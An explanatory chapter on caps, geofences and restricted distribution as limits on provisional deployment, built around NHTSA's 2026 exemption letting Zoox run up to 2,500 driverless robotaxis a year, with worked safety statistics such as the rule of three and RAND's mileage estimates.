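# Volume caps, geofences and restricted distribution as limits on provisional deployment

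## What a limit on exposure is

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, allowed Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary Zoox to put cars without steering wheels or pedals into commercial service. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these cars a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

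NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the equipment on Zoox's robotaxi outperforms what the ordinary standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, would work as it should (*Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, Claims Journal, 2026). This is an example of provisional deployment, which is real use that a regulator, or sometimes the maker itself, permits while the evidence on safety is incomplete, under conditions that it can change or withdraw. The use is real in that the passengers are making actual trips and the other people on the street are not participants in a test.

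Exposure is the amount of use that could cause harm. Depending on the product, regulators count it in vehicles, miles, flights, patients, users or requests to a computer service. Expected harm is roughly the harm per unit of use multiplied by the number of units. With a new product nobody knows the harm per mile or per patient, but a regulator can limit the number of miles or patients, and can set the limit low enough that total harm would be tolerable even under a pessimistic estimate of the rate.

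The arithmetic works when harm occurs one crash or one patient at a time. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) distinguishes individual risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective ones, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. A cap on the number of plants protects people much less than a cap on tubes of sunscreen, because an explosion at a single plant can harm many people.

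### How many, where and who

A volume cap limits the number of units a company may make, sell or operate in a given period. Zoox's cap, for example, is 2,500 cars a year.

A geofence is a boundary on a map outside which the product may not operate, enforced by law, software or both. Because a geofence limits only location, makers of automated cars also describe an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times in which the driving system is designed to work. The geofence and the ODD can differ. The ODD is the maker's engineering description, and a regulator may well confine the cars to a smaller area, or to calmer weather, than the maker believes they can handle.

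Restricted distribution allows only certified or enrolled people and sites to supply, prescribe or receive a product. It is the usual limit on exposure for dangerous medicines, and AI developers have begun to sort users of their strongest models into similar access tiers.

One permission can combine all of these limits. Under its permission, Zoox may not sell its cars to the public, and the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* also lists bans on driving in adverse weather and carrying unaccompanied children under eight.

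The other limits usually come with a time limit. NHTSA may exempt a manufacturer from federal safety standards for two or three years, according to its *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, and the Zoox exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). With an expiry date, the regulator does not have to build a case for ending the permission. The permission lapses unless the manufacturer asks for a renewal, which the regulation allows (eCFR).

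In the United States, several agencies can set such limits. NHTSA writes the federal safety standards for motor vehicles and can temporarily exempt a manufacturer from them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers in the state and charge them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft, including drones, and the airspace they fly in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and can require a safety programme that goes beyond the label, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS).

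Federal and state regulators' powers overlap. Smart Cities Dive reported that after the federal decision, Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides.

### Containing harm and gathering evidence

A limit on exposure is meant to avoid large-scale harm and to help people learn from a technology's early use. Both purposes come from a difficulty that the technology scholar David Collingridge described and van de Poel takes as a starting point. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on it, and change is hard. Van de Poel doubts that better prediction can remove the unknowns and prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, an approach with roots in Karl Popper's argument for small, piecemeal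 social experiments. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment of this kind include "consciously scaling up to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning".

*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, an article on the same idea, pairs learning with the ability to stop. It argues that treating a new technology as an experiment makes sense because experimenters monitor closely and work under conditions that let them stop. Limits on exposure make a deployment easier to end, because fewer people have come to rely on it and there is less to collect or switch off.

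US law on vehicle exemptions reflects both concerns. The statute, as published on govinfo, gives four grounds for an exemption, and one is that it would ease the "development or field evaluation" of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard. NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption on a different ground, judging its car at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The evidence-gathering comes from the exemption's conditions, which require the company to report on how its cars behave.

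A limit is meant to prevent harm and still produce data, but these aims conflict because the miles that could injure somebody are the same miles that produce the data. A cap tight enough to make harm very unlikely may therefore teach the regulator little. NHTSA's older demonstration programme suggests this problem. In a letter to Zoox, NHTSA counted 347 imported automated vehicles that it had exempted from 2016 through 2024 for 295 projects in 31 states, an average of about 1.2 vehicles per project. The hosts may have learned something from these projects, but one vehicle on its own route provides little evidence of how often a large fleet would crash.

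A limit on place or conditions also limits the evidence a deployment can produce. If a car never drives in bad weather, its clean record in good weather is almost no evidence that the weather restriction can be lifted. Widening such a limit therefore always means going somewhat beyond the evidence, and the decision is how far to go.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the trade-off mathematically. It distinguishes learning by doing, where scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where time alone reveals them, as with a side effect that takes years to appear. In the model, nobody knows whether a technology is good or bad. Society's payoff rises with the scale of use if it is good and falls if it is bad. A firm chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it. The firm's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's, which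 means that the firm captures more of the upside or bears less of the downside, so it is more willing than society to take risks. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

The regulator can tax the firm, forbid things, or do both, in any way that depends on what it has learned so far. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and however strong its appetite for risk. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, and sets that path as a moving cap. Below the cap, the firm chooses its own scale and pays no tax. The intuition is that a firm that chooses to stay under the cap gives up profit now to keep the option of staying small if bad news arrives. If that caution is worthwhile to a firm that likes risk more than society does, it is worthwhile to society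 too. A second theorem shows that, when scale comes in a finite number of steps, the adaptive limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.

The model supports the general idea of a cap that moves with the evidence. In the Zoox case, however, the cap is 2,500 in both years. What NHTSA can widen as the technology matures is the operational authorization, a separate document that sets where and how the cars may run. The model also assumes that scale never falls, which fits some products better than others. In the model, bad news can only stop the technology from expanding, whereas a regulator can order a fleet of cars off the road. Collingridge might have replied that a city used to robotaxis would not give them up so easily.

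### Trials, permanent rules and recalls

A clinical trial also exposes a limited number of people to something of uncertain safety, but it has an investigator, a protocol and participants who have agreed to be there. Van de Poel finds no such clear arrangement when a technology enters society. Companies, engineers and governments run the experiment between them, and they learn more by trial and error than by testing a hypothesis. Consent is the hardest part of a trial to reproduce. A pedestrian in Las Vegas, for example, has not agreed to take part, and asking every affected person would be close to impossible and would give each of them a veto. Van de Poel therefore asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, together with some say for the people affected and a way for them to withdraw.

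Provisional deployment also usually lacks a trial's control group, so regulators compare it with ordinary use instead, which can be misleading. The Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies report many minor incidents, while human drivers tend to report a crash only when it causes significant damage or injury.

A permanent restriction may look the same as a provisional one from outside. A low speed limit near a school restricts cars as firmly as any geofence, but nobody is collecting data in order to lift it. Drug restrictions can be hard to classify as one or the other. The section of US drug law on *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, published by govinfo, lets the FDA require such a strategy when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Experience can settle doubts about how large a risk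 is. But if the danger is already thoroughly known, more evidence about the drug will not remove the reason for the restriction, though evidence about the restriction itself might.

A limit on exposure applies before anyone knows whether a product has a defect, whereas a recall applies to units already in use after someone has found one. Claims Journal reported that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 to update the software, because the cars might fail to detect heavy smoke. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so the number affected depends on the size of the fleet when a fault is discovered.

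### Five questions to ask of any limit

Limits on cars, drones, medicines and AI models take such different forms that comparing them requires some common points, starting with **what is counted**. A cap on vehicles controls miles only loosely, since a robotaxi may work most of the day while a private car is parked for most of it. The period matters as much as the unit. The Associated Press described the Zoox cap as up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, but NHTSA allows 2,500 in each year, or 5,000 in total.

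The **control point** is the place in the supply chain where someone can check and enforce the limit. For a cap on production it is the factory, for a restricted drug it is often the pharmacy, and for an AI model that runs on its developer's computers it is the server. Some control points work only once. A pharmacist can refuse to hand over a drug but has little power over it afterwards. A company that keeps its cars or its model under its own control can be made to stop them later. Baker Donelson describes such a condition for Zoox, under which NHTSA can order every vehicle to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

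**What evidence comes back** determines whether the limit serves its second purpose. Zoox must report crashes within set times and file monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has complained that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, according to the Associated Press. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate, so they cannot tell whether a fleet whose crashes have doubled has become safer or more dangerous.

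Permissions also differ in who can revoke them, how quickly, and what they must show first. NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the Zoox authorization at its discretion. Other permissions can be revoked only after a hearing or proof of harm. Where federal and state agencies each hold a veto, any one of them may be enough to stop the service. A power to revoke is a weaker limit than its wording suggests if nobody expects the agency to use it.

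The last question is **the exit condition**, the evidence or event on which the regulator widens, tightens or lifts the limit. For the operational authorization, this is partly a safety record. For the exemption as a whole, NHTSA suggests that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has rewritten the standards that assume a human driver. Data from exempted cars are supposed to help the agency write national standards for automated driving, but the cap could disappear because the rules changed, even if the evidence from the capped fleet were still thin.

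## How much use it takes to learn whether something is safe

A regulator who caps a fleet needs to know how much harm the fleet might do and how much its safety record will prove. If a type of car kills one person per 100 million miles on average and the fleet drives 200 million miles, the expected number of deaths is two (the rate times the miles driven), but the actual number may be zero or five.

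To estimate a new product's rate of harm, the regulator has to work out which rates could plausibly have produced the harm observed so far. Early in a deployment there is often no harm to observe, but a clean record still provides information about the rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose people have used a product n times without a single harmful event, and let p be the unknown probability of harm in each use. The chance that one use passes without harm is 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

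(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

If a product is used n times with no harmful event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, n uses would produce at least one event more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound or close to it, and a clean record does not show which. The rule does not mean that the product has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

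If 3,000 people receive a drug in trials and none develops liver failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of liver failure is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the trials had about a 26% chance of producing at least one case, yet the drug will cause about 100 cases once a million people have taken it. The company would have needed about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

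Even that assumes doctors would recognise that the drug caused the case. Liver failure is rare enough in healthy people that one case raises suspicion, but heart attacks are common. If 1% of participants would have a heart attack without the drug, a trial of 3,000 people would see about 30. A drug that caused one more per 1,000 people would add three, and chance alone often changes the total by more than that.

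### What a capped fleet can show

The US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet at the legal cap of 2,500 vehicles would cover 125 million miles in a year if every vehicle were on the road from the first day and drove 50,000 miles, about four times as much as a private car. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.4.

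If the year passes with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 divided by 125 million, or 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The regulator can rule out a car three times as deadly as human drivers, but not one twice as deadly. A fleet that exactly matched human drivers would have about a one in four chance of no deaths in its first year.

The fleet has to drive about 272 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to the human rate. If the company adds another 2,500 cars at the start of the second year, the fleet drives 250 million miles a year and reaches that total about seven months into that year. One death along the way changes the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, more than the 375 million the fleet would drive in the two years of an exemption.

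As human driving gets safer, it also takes more miles to show that a machine is as safe. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a US rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, and showing that a machine matches that rate would take about 294 million miles.

With a proposed cap of 90,000 vehicles and the same mileage per car, the fleet would drive 4.5 billion miles a year and cover 272 million miles in about 22 days. At the 2025 human rate, crashes involving the fleet would kill about 50 people a year. If the robotaxi trips replaced trips that people would otherwise have driven themselves, total deaths would rise only if the robotaxis were less safe than those drivers.

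Both fleets must drive the same distance to produce the same evidence. Showing that a fatality rate is below p per mile takes about 3/p miles, a distance over which cars with a rate of p would be expected to kill three people. The cap determines how long those miles take to accumulate, which matters because people need time to react. If a regulator took a month to notice, confirm and stop a flaw, the smaller fleet would drive about 10 million miles with it and the larger fleet about 375 million.

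### *Driving to Safety* and the answers to it

Kalra and Paddock applied this argument to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. In a companion article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 such cars would need only six weeks.

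A record without any deaths is the easiest case. Once deaths occur, the analyst has to estimate a rate from a handful of events, and the precision improves only with the square root of their number. To know the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate, one would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers takes even more. Their main results, all at 95% confidence, are these:

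| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

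In 2016 Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, so all but the smallest of these mileages looked unattainable. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take a little under 16 months, but 11 billion would take about 53 years.

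As the table suggests, one solution is to count something more frequent than deaths. Waymo, for example, reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, over about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Insurance claims are more frequent still. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found statistically significant reductions in claims for property damage and injury. Human drivers would be expected to have about 0.3 deaths over that distance, so counting deaths would have shown almost nothing.

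A proxy is reliable only if it keeps its usual relation to the harm it stands for. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes per death, but nobody has established the ratio for automated drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found an 80% lower rate of crashes with reported injuries but only a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. Predicting injuries from police-reported crashes would therefore have overestimated them. The same method could underestimate injuries for a system that avoids most small collisions but occasionally fails badly at high speed.

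Conclusions about safety also depend on how failures are recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. If the log doesn't record which way the monitor failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data cautiously.

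Simulation can also provide evidence of safety. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, and a simulator can present rare and dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. But simulated miles are informative only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world. They test the car against dangers that somebody thought to include, and provisional deployment is partly meant to find dangers that nobody anticipated.

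The most mathematical answer is to use what people already know. The rule of three ignores any earlier evidence about the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a method that starts from an assessor's stated belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then makes the least favourable assumption about the remaining 10%. If the car has a clean record, this assumption is that a car that isn't very safe is only just worse than a human driver, because a slightly too dangerous car is the hardest kind to detect.

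An assessor who starts 90% confident in the car has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Reaching 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to roughly double them. A car only just worse than human drivers would get through 69 million miles without a death a little under half the time, while a car 100 times safer would almost always do so. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds, and the assessor needs only a quarter of the RAND distance. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs 476 million miles by the same method, well above the RAND distance.

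The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. That seems reasonable, but an assessor who took the 90% from the manufacturer's optimism would be accepting that optimism in place of about 200 million miles of driving.

### What the arithmetic assumes

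The rule's derivation multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is correct only if each mile is an independent test. Shared software breaks this condition because a weakness in it is present in every car at once. For example, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. A fault like the one behind Zoox's smoke recall could stay hidden for 100 million miles and then appear in every car near a wildfire on the same afternoon.

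Shared faults don't change the expected number of deaths, but they cluster the deaths into occasional very bad days separated by long quiet periods. A quiet period is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the rule of three implies. Zhao and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, but it seems least acceptable for the rare conditions that regulators worry about most.

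The arithmetic also assumes that the product stays the same while the miles accumulate. Traditional safety engineering similarly assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough and, apart from recalls, will need no further changes. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can support such a claim for self-driving cars. Companies update the software often, and some updates make a technology worse, as Fraade-Blanar and Kalra point out in *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards* (RAND, 2017). Strictly speaking, each new version restarts the count, and even Waymo would need well over a year on a single version to complete 275 million miles.

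An assessor can carry over only some of the evidence from an old version to a new one. Zhao and colleagues consider a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death and is then updated. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, their method requires about 19 million further miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it requires about 170 million, more than the old version needed in the first place. This is because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version, and they have only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

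Another assumption is that limited use resembles wide use. Drug trial participants are often healthier than the patients who will later take the drug. Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record provides little evidence about country roads. In Atlanta, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical driver covering Waymo's miles would have been involved in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and Waymo was involved in none. That is encouraging, but a fleet no better than the typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time, so confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta has to come mostly from its record in other cities.

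Limited use also complicates the benchmark. The national rate of 1.10 covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. A robotaxi on city streets should be compared with people driving cars on the same streets, but Fraade-Blanar and Kalra warn that the data on human drivers may not be good enough for that. If the right benchmark is lower than 1.10, the fleet needs more miles to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

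Finally, the arithmetic assumes that one unit can do only a limited amount of harm. A car crash usually kills one person or a few, so the number of crashes is a fair measure of the damage. But suppose each plant of a certain type has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. If a regulator caps the number of plants at 100, there is a 99% chance of no accident in the first year, but the expected number of deaths that year is 1,000. A year without an accident is evidence only that the annual rate is below about 3 in 100 per plant, which is 300 times the true rate. Statisticians call such harm heavy-tailed, because rare extreme events account for most of it. A cap serves neither of its purposes well here, because an accident-free year is nearly worthless as evidence and one permitted plant is enough to cause the disaster.

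### When a smaller cap costs more than it saves

If a new product is better than the one it replaces, a cap also does harm by keeping units off the market. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Kalra and David Groves built to estimate this harm. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve with use and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save about 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run and usually did so in the short run.

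The result depends heavily on the assumptions that cars improve by driving and that the early ones are at least slightly safer than people. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that it had not influenced the research. Even without the model, delay leads to more deaths if the cars are safer, but the regulator does not yet know whether they are.

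This rough comparison of a large and a small fleet keeps the earlier assumptions about mileage and assumes that robotaxis replace human driving and are either half as deadly as human drivers or three times as deadly. If they are half as deadly, a fleet of 90,000 would save about 25 lives a year and a fleet of 2,500 would save fewer than one. If they are three times as deadly, the large fleet would cause about 100 extra deaths in a full year, or about 25 if the regulator stopped it after three months. The regulator could plausibly act that soon, because a large fleet that dangerous would be involved in about 12 deaths in its first month, compared with about four at the human rate.

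If stopping the fleet takes three months, a mistaken expansion leads to about as many deaths as a year of needless delay. On these numbers, the small cap is better only if the fleet is more likely than not to be dangerous. If stopping the fleet takes a year, the small cap is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 20%.

The case for the small cap also weakens quickly as evidence arrives. Suppose the regulator initially sees a 20% chance that the cars are three times as deadly as human drivers. If they were, a small fleet would have only a 2% chance of getting through its first year without a death, so after such a year the regulator's estimate should fall below 1%. Keeping the same cap for a second year would then forgo saving more than 20 lives to guard against a danger that the first year had nearly ruled out. The calculation leaves out intermediate possibilities, such as cars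 30% worse than human drivers, which would take far longer to detect but would do less damage per mile in the meantime.

Koopman and Wagner would similarly accept deployment when the expected level of safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from real use quickly reduces the uncertainty. Salako and Muhammad describe a method in which safe operation at each stage supports a conservative prediction about a limited stretch of future driving, so that the fleet can grow as the predictions become more certain. Both approaches depend on a regulator or company that acts on evidence of safety problems.

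A tight cap is harder to justify when a deployment is easy to reverse. Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument rests on the value of the option to stay small, and that option is worth less for a fleet that a regulator can halt in a day. It is worth more for a product whose effects continue after people stop using it, or one that they can no longer give up, so delay is easier to defend in those cases.

Public reaction can make even a reversible deployment hard to resume. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash by "even a relatively safe autonomous vehicle" could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. A regulator who shares this concern has a reason to keep the first fleet smaller than the calculation above suggests, because a death in the first month would matter more than its effect on the safety statistics.

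## Caps on the number of vehicles

Congress set the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year that applies to Zoox decades before robotaxis existed. It intended the cap for ordinary cars, as a limit on exemptions from the safety standards, and the cap covers only vehicles that fail to meet at least one standard. A company whose robotaxis meet every standard can build any number of them, regardless of their driving software.

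### The ban and the exception

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their new cars meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the cars before they go on sale, but it can investigate afterwards. Federal law forbids anyone to make for sale, sell or import a vehicle that does not meet the standards. They cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors, glass and airbags, and many are written for vehicles with a human driver.

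The main exception is section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. It allows the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated the power to NHTSA, to exempt vehicles temporarily after finding that this would be in the public interest and that one of four grounds applies. This is called a "Part 555 exemption" because part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the procedure.

| Ground for the exemption | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
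|---|---|---|
| Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply | Open only to manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year | 3 years |
| It would ease the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |
| It would ease the development or field evaluation of a low-emission vehicle without lowering safety unreasonably | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |
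| Complying would keep the manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | 2 years |

The 10,000 figure applies to the company's total production. Section 30113 sets no separate ceiling on how many vehicles a hardship exemption may cover, so a small carmaker could in principle have its whole output exempted. The 2,500 figure applies to each exemption, not to the industry as a whole, so ten companies with one exemption each could add 25,000 vehicles a year between them. The 12 months can start on any date, so a company cannot build 2,500 cars in December and another 2,500 in January.

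Congress added the exemption provision in 1968 and rewrote it in 1972, according to the notes printed with the section, which give no reason for the cap of 2,500 vehicles. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so an exempted model at the cap would account for about one new vehicle in 6,400. The cap is sensible for a niche product whose faults should not matter much nationally, but it has no apparent connection to how many miles a fleet must drive before anyone can judge its safety.

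The same chapter of the code also caps replicas of old cars. A low-volume manufacturer may build up to 325 a year without meeting the vehicle standards, and must report each year how many it made. The law does not raise the limit for manufacturers with good records, so this cap serves only to contain harm.

### What expires after two years

The two-year term applies to when vehicles are built. Vehicles built under an exemption are subject to its terms for as long as they last, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, so a Zoox car built in July 2028 could still be carrying passengers years later. The cap therefore limits how fast a fleet grows but not its eventual size. With two renewals, a company could have 12,500 exempted cars on the road after five years if it scrapped none.

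To renew an exemption, a manufacturer has to repeat the original application process. If it applies at least 60 days before the exemption ends, which for Zoox means by about 1 June 2028, the old exemption stays in force until NHTSA decides. This rule removes much of the advantage of an expiry date. If NHTSA took as long over the renewal as it took over Zoox's first application, the company could go on building cars for most of a year past the end date.

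NHTSA can also end or change an exemption early if it finds that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone may petition the agency to do so.

### How Zoox got its exemption

Zoox first claimed that it needed no exemption and certified the car itself. Public material about the car made NHTSA doubt this, and in September 2022 the agency ordered the company to explain its certification. NHTSA opened a formal inquiry in March 2023, inspected two of the cars and sent Zoox its findings of apparent violations in December 2024. It closed the inquiry without permanently taking the cars off the road, and by then Zoox had chosen a different legal route.

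Under a 2015 amendment, a manufacturer that was already selling certified vehicles in the United States at the time may test any number of non-compliant vehicles on the road, as long as it agrees not to sell them. Zoox, a start-up founded in 2014, had sold none, so it did not qualify. In June 2025 it asked NHTSA for a demonstration exemption under section 30114, which allows exceptions for research and demonstrations and sets no maximum number of vehicles. In its request, Zoox stressed that it would own and run every vehicle itself, so that they would stay under its direct control.

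NHTSA gave Zoox permission on 4 August 2025, with 28 conditions. The permission covered a list of individual cars, so any additional car needed a new request. Zoox could not charge fares. It could drive only in named parts of Foster City, California (on roads with speed limits up to 40 mph), San Francisco (up to 25 mph) and Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas (up to 45 mph). Zoox also had to remove or cover any statement on the cars that they met all federal standards, which in practice settled the old dispute about its certification.

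One condition was a much lower cap than 2,500. Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the cars at a time until it had reported on a full month of public driving, given NHTSA performance data for August and met with the agency to hear its views. This cap limited the number of vehicles in use, as ceilings on drone fleets do.

A month with 50 cars could reveal a gross fault and show whether the reporting worked, but it could not show that the cars were safe. Zoox's cars drove more than 3 million miles in the year or so after its service opened to the public, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). With a fleet of about 100, that is roughly 29,000 miles per car per year, so 50 cars would drive about 120,000 miles in a month. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, they would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that they crash no more often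 than human drivers do.

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after the demonstration permit. NHTSA announced the application in September in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), then sent the company further questions about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. In March 2026 the agency opened a 30-day comment period with *Zoox* (2026), which invited views on the application and on what terms a grant should carry. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, was among the supporters. The exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, just over eleven months after the application.

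The exemption frees Zoox's car from parts of eight standards, covering windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. Most of the conflicts arise because the car has no driver. The brake standard, for instance, requires a pedal, but Zoox designed the car never to be driven by a human.

Part 555, as written, covered only vehicles made after an exemption took effect, so the grant alone did not cover the cars Zoox had already built. Their demonstration permit was due to expire on 4 August 2026, and Zoox would then have 15 days to prove that it had exported the cars, destroyed them or taken them off public roads. On the day of the grant, NHTSA changed the regulation through an interim final rule, which an agency issues before taking comments. The amendment lets NHTSA's administrator decide which vehicles an exemption covers.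 NHTSA (2026) kept the comment period open until 30 September after a request from the carmakers' trade association. Zoox could now use its existing fleet of about 105 cars, and it planned to charge for rides in Las Vegas from 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

The change will continue to apply after this case. The law firm Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers can now start production before they have an exemption. This saves time, but the company bears the risk of a refusal. NHTSA may also have to decide an application after the company has already built hundreds of cars, which would make it harder to refuse.

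### Operational authorizations

Zoox's exemption sets the number of vehicles and the standards they need not meet, and the operational authorization governs how the company may use them. NHTSA adopted this arrangement because it had found the old process poorly suited to automated driving, where the software, the service area and the weather a car can handle may all change within a two-year term.

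NHTSA discusses the conditions with the applicant, then issues the first authorization together with the grant. The company can immediately start building and deploying vehicles under those conditions. When it wants to enter a new city, drop a restriction or add a capability, it asks NHTSA for a change, which the agency can approve by issuing a modified authorization. NHTSA puts each version in the public docket. The guidance provides for public comment on the application but describes no such step for later changes, so the public may learn of an expansion only after NHTSA has approved it.

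The conditions on Zoox go well beyond where and in what weather its cars may run. According to Carrier Management (2026), all remote operators must be in the United States, and Zoox must publish maps of where its cars run and report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. Baker Donelson adds that trained remote assistants must be available at all times and that Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. The ban on selling cars to the public supports all the other terms, because a private owner could not easily supply monthly reports or obey an order to stop, whereas Zoox can halt every car from its own control centre.

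NHTSA can also withdraw the authorization more easily than the exemption, because it does not need to make the findings required to end the exemption. If NHTSA suspended the authorization, Zoox could still build 2,500 cars a year but could not use them, which would give it a strong reason to fix the problem.

The authorization has to address the driving software because the decision to grant an exemption hardly does. NHTSA noted in the grant, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver. The agency added that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

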